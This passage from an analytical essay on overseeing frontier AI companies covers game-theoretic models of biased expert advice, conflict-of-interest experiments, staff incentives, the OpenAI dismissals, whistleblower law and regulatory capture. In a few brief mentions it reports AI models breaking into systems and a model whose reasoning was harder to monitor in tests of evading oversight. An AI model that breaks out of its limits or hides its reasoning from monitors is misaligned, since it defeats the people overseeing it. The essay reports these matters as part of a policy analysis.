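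At b = 0.3, the formula gives a boundary of −0.1 between the two messages, which is off the scale. The company would give the same reassurance whatever it knew, so its advice carries no information. Letting it decide freely gives a loss of 0.3², or 0.0900, slightly more than the loss from deciding with no information. Capping its choice at 0.7 reduces the loss to 0.0540.

If an outside body could measure t exactly, the regulator would lose nothing. The measurement is therefore worth the regulator's loss under the best alternative, which is 0.0087 at the smaller bias and 0.0540 at the larger. The larger bias is only three times the smaller, but it makes outside verification about six times as valuable. If the regulator is not allowed to hand over the decision, verification is worth 0.0308 at the smaller bias and 0.0833 at the larger, a bit under three times as much.

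These results support Schmidt more than one might expect. At b = 0.1, a regulator that listens to the company and then decides loses three times as much as one that lets the company decide. Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) shows more generally that delegation beats communication unless the conflict of interest is large compared with the listener's uncertainty. In the version of the model used here, delegation is better whenever advice can convey any information, which requires b below 0.25. This is because a biased expert's decision is off only by the bias, whereas the same expert's advice has to be vague to be believed.

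But the regulator must not overrule the company's choice. If the company picks 0.6, the regulator can work out that t is 0.5 and will be tempted to overrule it, and a company that expects this will choose differently from the start. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves the listener worse off unless the conflict is extreme. A government may find it hard to promise not to intervene, since the next government can change the law. Schmidt also wanted the companies to set the boundaries themselves, whereas the best rule in the table has the regulator set the outer one.

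### What the model leaves out

A squared loss counts excessive laxity as no worse than an equal amount of excessive strictness, which is a poor fit for a decision about a model that might help someone start an epidemic. Suppose instead that laxity is k times as bad. With b = 0.1, letting the company decide freely is still better than having the regulator set a level without knowing t, until k reaches about 23. Past that point, the regulator does better by setting a strict level, about 0.17, without knowing t. Anyone who thinks a lax decision could kill a great many people will put k far above 23. Even then, a ceiling of 0.17 is better than a fixed level of 0.17, because the company will choose a lower level when t is very low.

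A real regulator does not know b either, but a ceiling can tolerate some error in the estimate. A regulator that assumes b is 0.1 when it is really 0.3 sets its ceiling at 0.9 instead of 0.7. This raises its loss from 0.0540 to 0.0633, which is still lower than if it decided without the expert's information.

The regulator may also be wrong to treat all values of t as equally likely. In an example equivalent to one in Jia's *Random Cap* (2026), t is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal chances, and b is 0.1. If the regulator allows only those two levels, the company will choose the one that matches t, and the regulator loses nothing. The best ceiling would leave it with an expected loss of 0.005. Jia also shows that a regulator that knows the average of t but not how its values are spread, and wants to guard against the worst case, should draw the ceiling at random. Few legislatures would adopt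 such a rule. Jia's finding that ceilings should be lower when the bias is larger is easier to apply.

The claim that advice conveys nothing at b = 0.3 holds only when the company sends a single message. Goltsman and colleagues show that a neutral mediator can reduce the regulator's loss by adding some noise to the company's report before passing it on. The noise weakens the link between what the company says and what the regulator does, so the company has less to gain from exaggerating. By their formula, the best mediator cuts the loss at b = 0.3 modestly, from 0.0833 to 0.0700, which is a smaller reduction than a ceiling achieves.

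The model's most doubtful assumption is that the company knows t. Anthropic, for example, overlooked its own models' break-ins for months. When the expert knows t only partly, delegating to the expert leads to larger losses than the table shows.

### Second opinions and hard evidence

A regulator that distrusts one expert may ask another. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) describes two experts who both know t and speak in turn, each aware of the other. If both are biased in the same direction, consulting a second expert doesn't help the regulator. In one example, where the biases are 1/40 and 1/9, the regulator loses 0.0083 if it asks only the less biased expert and at least 0.0247 if it relies on answers from both.

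Experts with opposite biases are much more useful. Suppose a cautious expert, who wants a lower level of permissiveness than is right, speaks first, and a company with b = 0.1 speaks second. The regulator follows the cautious expert unless the company names a level at least 0.2 higher, in which case it follows the company. If t is 0.5, the company wants 0.6. If the cautious expert truthfully says 0.5, the company can get 0.7 by objecting, but it gains nothing, because 0.7 is as far from 0.6 as 0.5 is. If the cautious expert says 0.45, the company objects and gets 0.65, which the cautious expert likes even less than 0.5, so the cautious expert tells the truth.

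This works for every t below 1 − 2b. Above that, the scale has no room for a big enough objection. The regulator's average loss falls to 0.0007 at b = 0.1 and to 0.0180 at b = 0.3, where the company alone would have conveyed nothing. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that a chance for rebuttal can bring out the whole truth. But two extremists, whose biases are at least half the length of the scale, reveal nothing even together.

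If Anthropic and OpenAI both want looser rules for frontier models, a regulator learns little by asking one whether the other is right about how strict the rules should be. An evaluator paid by the company may add just as little. A campaign group has the opposite bias, but in Krishna and Morgan's model the cautious expert knows as much as the company does, and few campaigners know what happened in a company's latest training run. Opposing experts are therefore most useful once the critic has access to the company's information.

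Having experts with opposite biases is not always best. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* models a principal who cannot do a task and must delegate it to one of two biased, imperfectly informed experts. The experts exaggerate their biases, and the principal prefers them to be equally biased rather than opposed. A government choosing one of two firms to carry out an audit is closer to this situation than to a hearing with two witnesses.

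So far, this section has considered claims that the regulator cannot check. The company's position changes when it has evidence that the regulator can check, such as a test record. Suppose the company can either prove what t is or stay silent, and the regulator at first treats silence as an average case, 0.5. Any company with t above 0.5 will then show its evidence. Only companies with t below 0.5 now stay silent, so the regulator treats silence as 0.25, and every company above 0.25 has a reason to show its evidence. The same reasoning repeats until only the very worst companies have anything to gain from silence.

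This works only if the regulator knows that the evidence exists. If some companies may never have run a test, a company with a terrible result can withhold it and pass for one of them. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that a sophisticated listener who knows enough about the relevant facts and the parties' motives may get all the information from a single interested party. If the listener is naive or poorly informed, competition between the parties is generally not enough, though it can help if their interests are sufficiently opposed. A regulator thus needs some expertise even to ask for the right documents. A law that requires particular tests also helps, because a missing result then looks suspicious.

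### Does it help to disclose the conflict?

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to make the expert declare it. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener already knows the bias and corrects for it perfectly. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether real people correct for a bias that has been disclosed.

Cain's doctoral dissertation describes the experiment in detail. The researchers assigned 147 Carnegie Mellon University students to be either advisers or estimators. The estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars, which held $18.16 on average, and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The advisers could examine each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

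In one group, advisers and estimators both earned more when the estimator was accurate, and the advisers suggested $16.48 on average. In a second group, advisers earned more the higher the estimator guessed, but the estimators did not know this. Those advisers suggested $20.16 on average. Advisers in the third group had the same conflict of interest, but a bold note under their advice told the estimator about it. They suggested $24.16 on average.

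The advisers also gave private estimates, which earned them money if accurate, so the researchers could compare the advice with what the advisers believed. Advisers without a conflict gave advice within about a dollar of their private estimates. Those with an undisclosed conflict added $3.32 to their estimates, and those with a disclosed one added more than $7.

Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest because they expect the listener to discount what they say, and because they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Disclosure could still have helped if the estimators had discounted the advice enough to offset the extra exaggeration, but they generally did not.

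In a separate experiment in the dissertation, Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as how many people live in the United States, and gave them a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some students also read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

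Later experiments found more favorable results for disclosing conflicts of interest. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reports that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation (Koch and Schmidt) or when listeners could punish bad advice (Church and Kuang). Sah found that it helped when advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first.

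Cain and Banker doubt that these results carry over to real life, because the experiments made lying too easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, and many gave figures outside it. In Church and Kuang's study, bad advice was sure to bring a penalty if the listener chose to impose sanctions, a limitation Church and Kuang acknowledged. Real advisers mostly persuade themselves that the profitable answer is also the right one, and nobody can prove otherwise. Cain helped run the original experiments and so has a stake in this argument too, but anyone can check the criticism against the experiments' designs.

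In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy report another coin-jar experiment, this time with advisers who had to worry about their reputations. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. A regulator that needs to know what happened inside Google cannot switch to a competing adviser, because only Google can tell it.

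AI companies' stake in AI rules is well known, so declaring it would add little. A regulator learns more when individual advisers declare their interests, such as shares in a company. But the experiments suggest that declarations work best when someone can catch the adviser saying something false. An outsider with access can repeat a company's test and embarrass the company if it misreported the result, but a claim that its safeguards are "appropriate" is too vague to disprove in this way.

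### Which way are the AI companies biased?

So far b has been positive, meaning that the company wants looser rules than it should get. If b were −0.1, the boundary between the two messages would move from 0.3 to 0.7, and the warning, "below 0.7", would become the vague one. A regulator therefore needs to know whether the company wants rules that are too loose or too strict before it can tell whether to trust warnings or reassurances. Critics accuse the AI companies of both.

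One charge against AI companies is that they play down risks to avoid rules that would cost them money and slow them down. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and only weak obligations to share what they know about risks. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The letter is good evidence of a motive, since its signatories were in a position to know, but it did not identify a particular risk that a company had hidden. A more concrete example is Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without the promised model card. Google replied that it had tested the model, but this doesn't explain why it withheld the results.

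The opposite charge is that companies exaggerate risks. A technology that might overpower humanity sounds valuable to own, and fear of it may attract investors and lead to rules that small rivals can't afford to follow. Tom's Hardware describes the recent evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic are fierce competitors, but in July 2026 Axios reported that both were warning American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models. In September Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, called the timing of the companies' requests for slower development "very suspicious".

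The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because a Chinese model that is nearly as good as an American one is both a greater commercial threat and more dangerous if misused. An honest company and a cynical one would therefore start to worry at the same time. Loke herself thinks the companies have both motives. Catherine Flick of the University of Staffordshire told Tom's Hardware that people remove open-weight models' tendency to refuse harmful requests and then share the models publicly, which makes misuse hard to prevent. So the warnings may well be true, whatever their motive. The charge about investors relies even more heavily on motive. The companies need a lot of money and have little to stop customers from leaving, but this doesn't show that they exaggerate.

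At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman asked for licences for the most capable models and addressed the worry about rivals by saying that the rules should not slow down small start-ups or open-source projects. That was a fair answer then, when open models were well behind. It is less convincing now that some are close enough to the frontier to fall under such rules themselves.

The two charges are compatible, since a company's interest depends on what it is talking about. It gains if people think that AI in general is immensely powerful, that its own model is safe to release and that its rival's is not. The launch of GPT-6 Astra shows why a regulator should judge each statement separately. OpenAI announced that the share of misaligned outcomes on an internal test had fallen from 18.8 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 percent with Astra. It also said that Astra's written reasoning was harder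 to monitor than its predecessor's in tests of its ability to evade oversight. The first statement helps to sell the model, so a regulator should want someone outside OpenAI to repeat the test. The second deserves more belief than a warning from OpenAI about a Chinese model would, because OpenAI is disclosing a specific defect in its own product.

Even admitting a fault can help a company, though. Cain's dissertation cites research in which managers who released bad news about future earnings seemed more credible afterwards, at least for a while. A regulator may more readily believe a company's next reassurance after it admits a fault, but still has to check that reassurance.

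## Do staff share their company's interests?

The models of advice in the last section treat a company as a single expert with a single bias. In practice, an overseer gets its answers from particular engineers and managers, who may disagree with how their company behaves. How far the overseer can rely on them depends on their ties to the company and on what happens to employees who speak against it.

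### What ties staff to a company

Frontier companies pay staff partly in shares, whose value has risen so fast that colleagues doing the same job can have very different amounts at stake. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* puts Anthropic's valuation at around $4 billion in September 2023, $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May 2026. Shares worth $100,000 at the first valuation could have been worth somewhat less than $24 million at the last, because the company issued new shares in between. Shares worth $100,000 when granted in February 2026 would have grown to about $240,000 by May. If employees declare only that they hold shares, an overseer can't tell how much each of them has at stake.

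Staff of a private company can usually sell shares only when the company arranges it. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares in one such sale. A stock market listing lets staff sell freely, normally after a wait of some months. In June 2026 Anthropic submitted confidential draft papers for a listing, and it had made its full filing by late October, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Bad news about safety could lower the value of shares that staff can't yet sell.

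Suppose an employee holds $5 million of shares and a strict new rule would take 1 percent off the company's value. The rule would cost her $50,000, so she has a motive to argue against it. But many of the facts an overseer needs, such as whether a grader could read a model's reasoning, would barely move the share price. She could still lose her job and any shares she has not yet earned by speaking out, so shares probably do more to keep staff quiet than to make them lie.

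Contracts also restrict what staff may say. Confidentiality agreements bar them from sharing secrets, and non-disparagement agreements bar them from criticising the company at all. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which also forbade them to mention that it existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former staff from them. Before that, an overseer who interviewed former staff could have heard only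 praise and been unable to find out why.

Loyalty is hard to measure. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within five days. But a planned sale of staff shares was also at risk, so employees may have acted out of loyalty, self-interest or both.

Employees' career prospects depend more on the industry than on any one employer. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, left for Anthropic and later started Thinking Machines, another AI company. Someone like him can fall out with one company and still work elsewhere in the industry, but a reputation for leaking would hurt most researchers' prospects at every AI company.

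### Who joins in the first place

People who think AI won't matter much, or that nobody should build it, rarely apply to frontier AI companies. Staff may therefore agree with their employer about AI because they agreed before they joined.

In October 2026 Anthropic published *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey comparing its staff with the American public. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 1,334 staff and 10,980 US adults answered in August. The table also includes some results from TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* and the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*.

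| | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Think AI can already carry out and publish a scientific study as a professional would | about 25% | about 25% |
| Expect it to do so by 2027 | about 90% | 38% |
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of their own work that they expect AI to be able to do by 2030 | 75% | 28% (workers only) |
| Economic growth in 2030 implied by the median answers | 17.1% | 5.4% |

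Selection could produce a gap like this without anyone changing their mind. If potential recruits started with the same beliefs as the public, those who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 would have to be about sixteen times as likely as the others to join Anthropic and stay there. The real figure is probably lower, because Anthropic recruits from a more optimistic group. Americans in computing, engineering and science who regularly use AI expect it to be able to do 40 percent of their work by 2030, though this is still far below the staff's 75 percent.

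Staff also know more, since they have larger AI budgets and often try models before release. TecnoAndroid objects that if privileged access explained the gap, the two groups should also disagree about what AI can do today, and they mostly agree. The objection is good but not decisive, because staff have watched several generations of models develop from inside the company, and that experience may help them more in judging the speed of progress than in judging current abilities.

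Money might also explain part of the gap. Anthropic's value depends on what people expect AI to do, so its staff profit if others come to share their beliefs. But the published findings don't break down responses by how many shares staff hold, or include what staff believed before they joined, so they can't distinguish financial bias from the effects of who joins the company or what staff know.

People can be optimistic about AI without owning shares in a frontier company. Pew Research Center (2025) found AI experts in general far more positive than the public, though both groups worried about lax government oversight. According to WSOC-TV's *Everyday Americans are much more pessimistic about AI than the experts*, 56 percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. But the share was 63 percent among male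 experts and only 36 percent among female experts, so expertise can't fully explain the optimism.

The staff could still be right, and the forecast about scientific studies can be checked at the end of 2027. Their forecasts also don't show what rules they want. Most of the staff expected American unemployment to exceed 12 percent in 2030, up from 4.2 percent now, and someone who believes that might well want strict rules. Still, a government that filled an advisory panel with company staff would get people who already agreed about the future.

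### Resignations and open letters

The thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who wrote the open letter of June 2024 also asked for a "right to warn". They wanted companies to:

- give up agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body
- support a culture of open criticism
- refrain from punishing staff who went public after other routes had failed.

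The signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them came from legal activity. All the current OpenAI employees among them signed anonymously.

Beebom's *OpenAI Facing Internal Conflicts Amid Sam Altman's Push for Moneymaking Products*, drawing on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, reports that as many as 20 researchers and executives left OpenAI that year. It also says that OpenAI gave its researchers nine days to test the model GPT-4o for safety, because Altman wanted to launch it before a Google event. They worked 20 hours a day and had no time to double-check the results. OpenAI maintained that the model was safe to release, but after the launch its researchers found that GPT-4o exceeded the company's own limit for persuasiveness, a fact that an overseer can act on and that nobody outside OpenAI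 could have supplied.

Most public warnings by departing staff contain fewer facts. The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in 2025, and Wired reported that his parting message described a tension between rigorous research and advocacy for the company. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, three days before the company announced a $30 billion funding round. According to HackerNoon's *アントロピックの安全性と成長に関する380億ドルの質問*, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but declined to say what Anthropic had done wrong. David Robinson left OpenAI's safety team in September and blamed the company's "unimpeded optimism" in an article for The Atlantic (Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026)).

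The most influential resignation was that of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic the same month. He said that the leading companies, including his former employer OpenAI, were "gaming with our lives" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*). Such warnings deserve attention because they go against the speaker's financial interest, especially if the speaker keeps shares after leaving. But they are mostly judgements about danger, and other people with the same inside knowledge judge differently.

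People who sign open letters give up less. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Jasmine Wang of OpenAI later put the number of signers at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10 percent of all frontier company staff.

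The letter is poor evidence that staff oppose their employers. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Both companies welcomed it, as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. A slowdown that bound everyone would not make any company fall behind its competitors. The signers also disagree with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

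### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Wang, who had coined the term "pacing", and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The fullest account is The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper that urged companies to preserve their ability to monitor models' chains of thought. In the summer of 2026, Balesni helped write a proposal for companies to agree not to adopt designs that hide this reasoning. He says he had OpenAI's permission to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack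 and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On September 1 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the report "confused". OpenAI began looking for the leaker, and its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Greenblatt of passing on the information. They saw that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

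The researchers say OpenAI never explained in writing what information they had mishandled. Korbak says the company told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, which she had been given for recruiting and had asked the company to remove. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes.

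In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking the story and say it undermined their own work. Greenblatt also denies giving confidential information to The Information.

OpenAI says that a thorough investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that they had done so more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI's statement of October 9, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), describes a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter had covered. It says that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that the company generally keeps employment matters private. A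 spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company did not object to Wang's mailbox access in itself.

No public evidence shows which account is right. OpenAI may be unable to prove a breach without revealing what it wants to protect, and the researchers can't rebut an accusation whose details they say they have never seen. In April 2024, OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks (Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*). Aschenbrenner later said the real reason was a security concern he had taken to the board. Two disputed cases don't establish a pattern, though some former staff see one.

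Other staff don't know who is right but still have to decide what they can safely say. Balesni wrote on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones, a description the company disputed (CNBC (2026)). In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz expects the dismissals to discourage people from speaking, whatever the facts turn out to be.

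The three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules seem sensible on either account, since they would protect both secrets and staff. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and later announced that it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers worked inside the company.

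### What whistleblower law covers

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law written for AI whistleblowers. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or violations of the law itself. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Employees may report to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority, or to someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

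The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who discovers the same danger does not qualify, and neither does a contractor. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces the narrow eligibility to late amendments. An older California law protects employees more generally when they report suspected illegality to the government, but it doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law.

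Senate Bill 53 also does not cover disclosures to journalists or private evaluators. The law would probably not help Korbak if OpenAI dismissed him for how he communicated with METR. It might help if OpenAI dismissed him for his internal warnings, as he believes and OpenAI denies, and a court found those warnings serious and specific enough. This gap matters more now that California plans to license private bodies to verify AI safety, because an engineer who talks frankly to one of them would not have the protection that the law gives to someone who reports to the attorney general.

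The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect a wider group, including contractors. It would cover reports of substantial dangers even if no law had been broken, and companies could not use contracts to remove the protection. As introduced, the bill covers reports to regulators, Congress and people inside the company, but not to private evaluators. The European Union's whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. They cover contractors and former workers and in some circumstances protect people who go public, but they are of little use to most frontier company staff, who work in the United States.

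### Can staff keep a company honest?

Some people think staff are already an important check. Shaunna Thomas, who runs the campaign group Guardrails Alliance, argued in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* that insiders are crucial to everyone's safety while there are no clear regulations. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says that pressure from staff, journalists and campaigners has achieved a remarkable amount for the effort involved. He thinks this is partly because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and partly because the companies fear losing talent if staff decide they are working for the bad guys.

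The best example is OpenAI's retreat over non-disparagement agreements, which came within days of the Vox report. The events of September 2026 are harder to interpret. After Coxon resigned, Amodei called for a slower pace and promised to admit outside evaluators, and Altman followed. But Amodei had already signed the July letter, and Altman had said that month that companies might have to pace development. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in had also just alarmed the public. The resignation may have sped up the promises, but it didn't give either man the idea of slowing down.

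Staff can use the same power against oversight. In November 2023 OpenAI's employees used it to overturn a decision by the board, whose job was to supervise the company. Staff may also not know enough to object. Wiblin complains that Anthropic promoted a draft federal AI bill privately, which made it very hard for people inside or outside the company to object. And each time a critic resigns, the remaining staff are, on the whole, a little more comfortable with what the company is doing.

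Threatening to leave gives frontier researchers leverage because they are hard to replace. In Anthropic's survey, 95 percent of staff expected the company to employ more people in a year, so they are not about to lose this leverage. But the median respondent also expected AI to be able to do 95 percent of the work of developing a new model by the end of 2030. If that is right, resignations will put much less pressure on a company at the time when its models are most powerful.

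## How do the companies influence the rules written for them?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* quotes his conclusion that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Rules can keep out new competitors or hold up prices, and the companies that gain from them have more reason to fight for them than each member of the public has to oppose them. Suppose that each year a rule earns five companies an extra $100 million each and costs 100 million households $6 each. The households lose $600 million in total, more than the $500 million the companies gain, but $6 is too little for any one household to spend money fighting the rule.

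Most people who warn about regulatory capture in AI mean Stigler's version, in which large companies ask for demanding rules that small rivals can't meet. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition that also covers companies lobbying for weak rules or none.

In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described another route, which she called information capture. American agencies have to consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, so a company that can afford to submit a great deal of technical material has an advantage over people who can't digest or answer it. Wagner described regulators with too much information. A regulator of frontier AI may instead have too little, because the company decides what to reveal, and companies can exploit that too.

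In 2013, James Kwak described cultural capture, through which an industry can influence its regulators without money or deception. He argued that regulators are more likely to adopt a position if the people advancing it seem to belong to their own group, move in their social circles or have higher status than they do. Regulators captured in this way would sincerely deny it. Kwak was writing about finance, where he thought regulators had come to identify with the industry.

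### Capture or a good argument?

Officials change their minds because of what companies tell them, and sometimes they are right to. Wei and colleagues therefore attribute a policy to capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. The first condition is hard to apply because people disagree about what the public interest is. The experts interviewed for the study named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

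The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has warned that a rule that matches what one group wanted is not proof of capture, since the group may have been right. How the rule came about is better evidence. An official who was persuaded can usually name the argument that persuaded them, and other people can then check it. It also matters whether critics heard the argument in time to answer it. If a professor made the same point a year earlier without effect, the company's status probably helped sway the official. And if the company's factual claim turns out to be false but the rule stays the same, persuasion is a poor explanation for the rule.

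### What experts and public records show

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. The interviewees were mostly American and included a congressional staffer, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers kept them anonymous so that they could speak freely, and did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

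| Channel | What it means | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Framing the problem, the standards or the measures of success | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or promoting researchers who then influence policy | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to people with technical or social prestige | 7 |
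| Media capture | Influencing journalists or what the media report | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money and favours | 4 |
| Information overload | Swamping officials with material | 1 |

Companies can set the agenda in ways that look helpful. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. The company knows the numbers better and can always produce more, so the official loses the argument even when the disagreement is about something else, such as how much risk to accept. Schmidt's claim that no outsider can understand what is possible has the same effect if officials believe it. Another interviewee described executives who dismiss critics by saying that real builders, who understand AI, aren't afraid of it.

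Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. They feared weak regulation, or none, much more than rules designed to shut out competitors. Only three discussed such rules, and one of the three thought regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars.

These counts show what a small group of informed people noticed, and some might not have thought of a channel if it hadn't been on the list. The interviews included nobody from the companies, who might have disagreed, and they predate almost all the events in this section. Still, nine interviewees named the withholding of information, and only one named the flooding Wagner describes.

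For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected the 13,698 comments that ten American federal agencies had received in 40 proceedings on AI. They removed duplicates, mass campaigns and anything under two pages, which left 2,664. They then used language models to extract every source the comments cited and to classify the commenters by type.

Businesses cited sources less often than every other kind of organisation. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles roughly eight times as often as businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate, so companies may leave legal arguments to their trade associations.

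The researchers also expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, as food companies do in public health consultations, but they found no reliable difference. 38 commenters accounted for 55 percent of all citations to a commenter's own work. Of these commenters, 13 were civil society organisations and 10 were businesses.

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. This seems right within the limits of their method, but the method would miss some of what Wagner worried about. Wagner was concerned about volume, and they compared comments of equal length. A company that described its own unpublished test results without citing anything would also appear to supply no evidence, although nobody else could have supplied it. They also could not measure whether any citation changed an official's mind.

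Comments may not matter much. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Companies also have other ways to be heard. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 percent of them. In 2026 some people in the industry could phone the president.

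### How 90 days became 30

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview alarmed Washington by finding thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities. The White House responded by drafting an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Under the draft, reproduced in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, developers could voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The draft expressly ruled out any mandatory licence.

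Officials briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Reflection AI and others on the order two days before its planned signing, according to The Information. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's lobbyist Chris Lehane broadly supported the order, while other companies wanted to cut the 90 days to 14.

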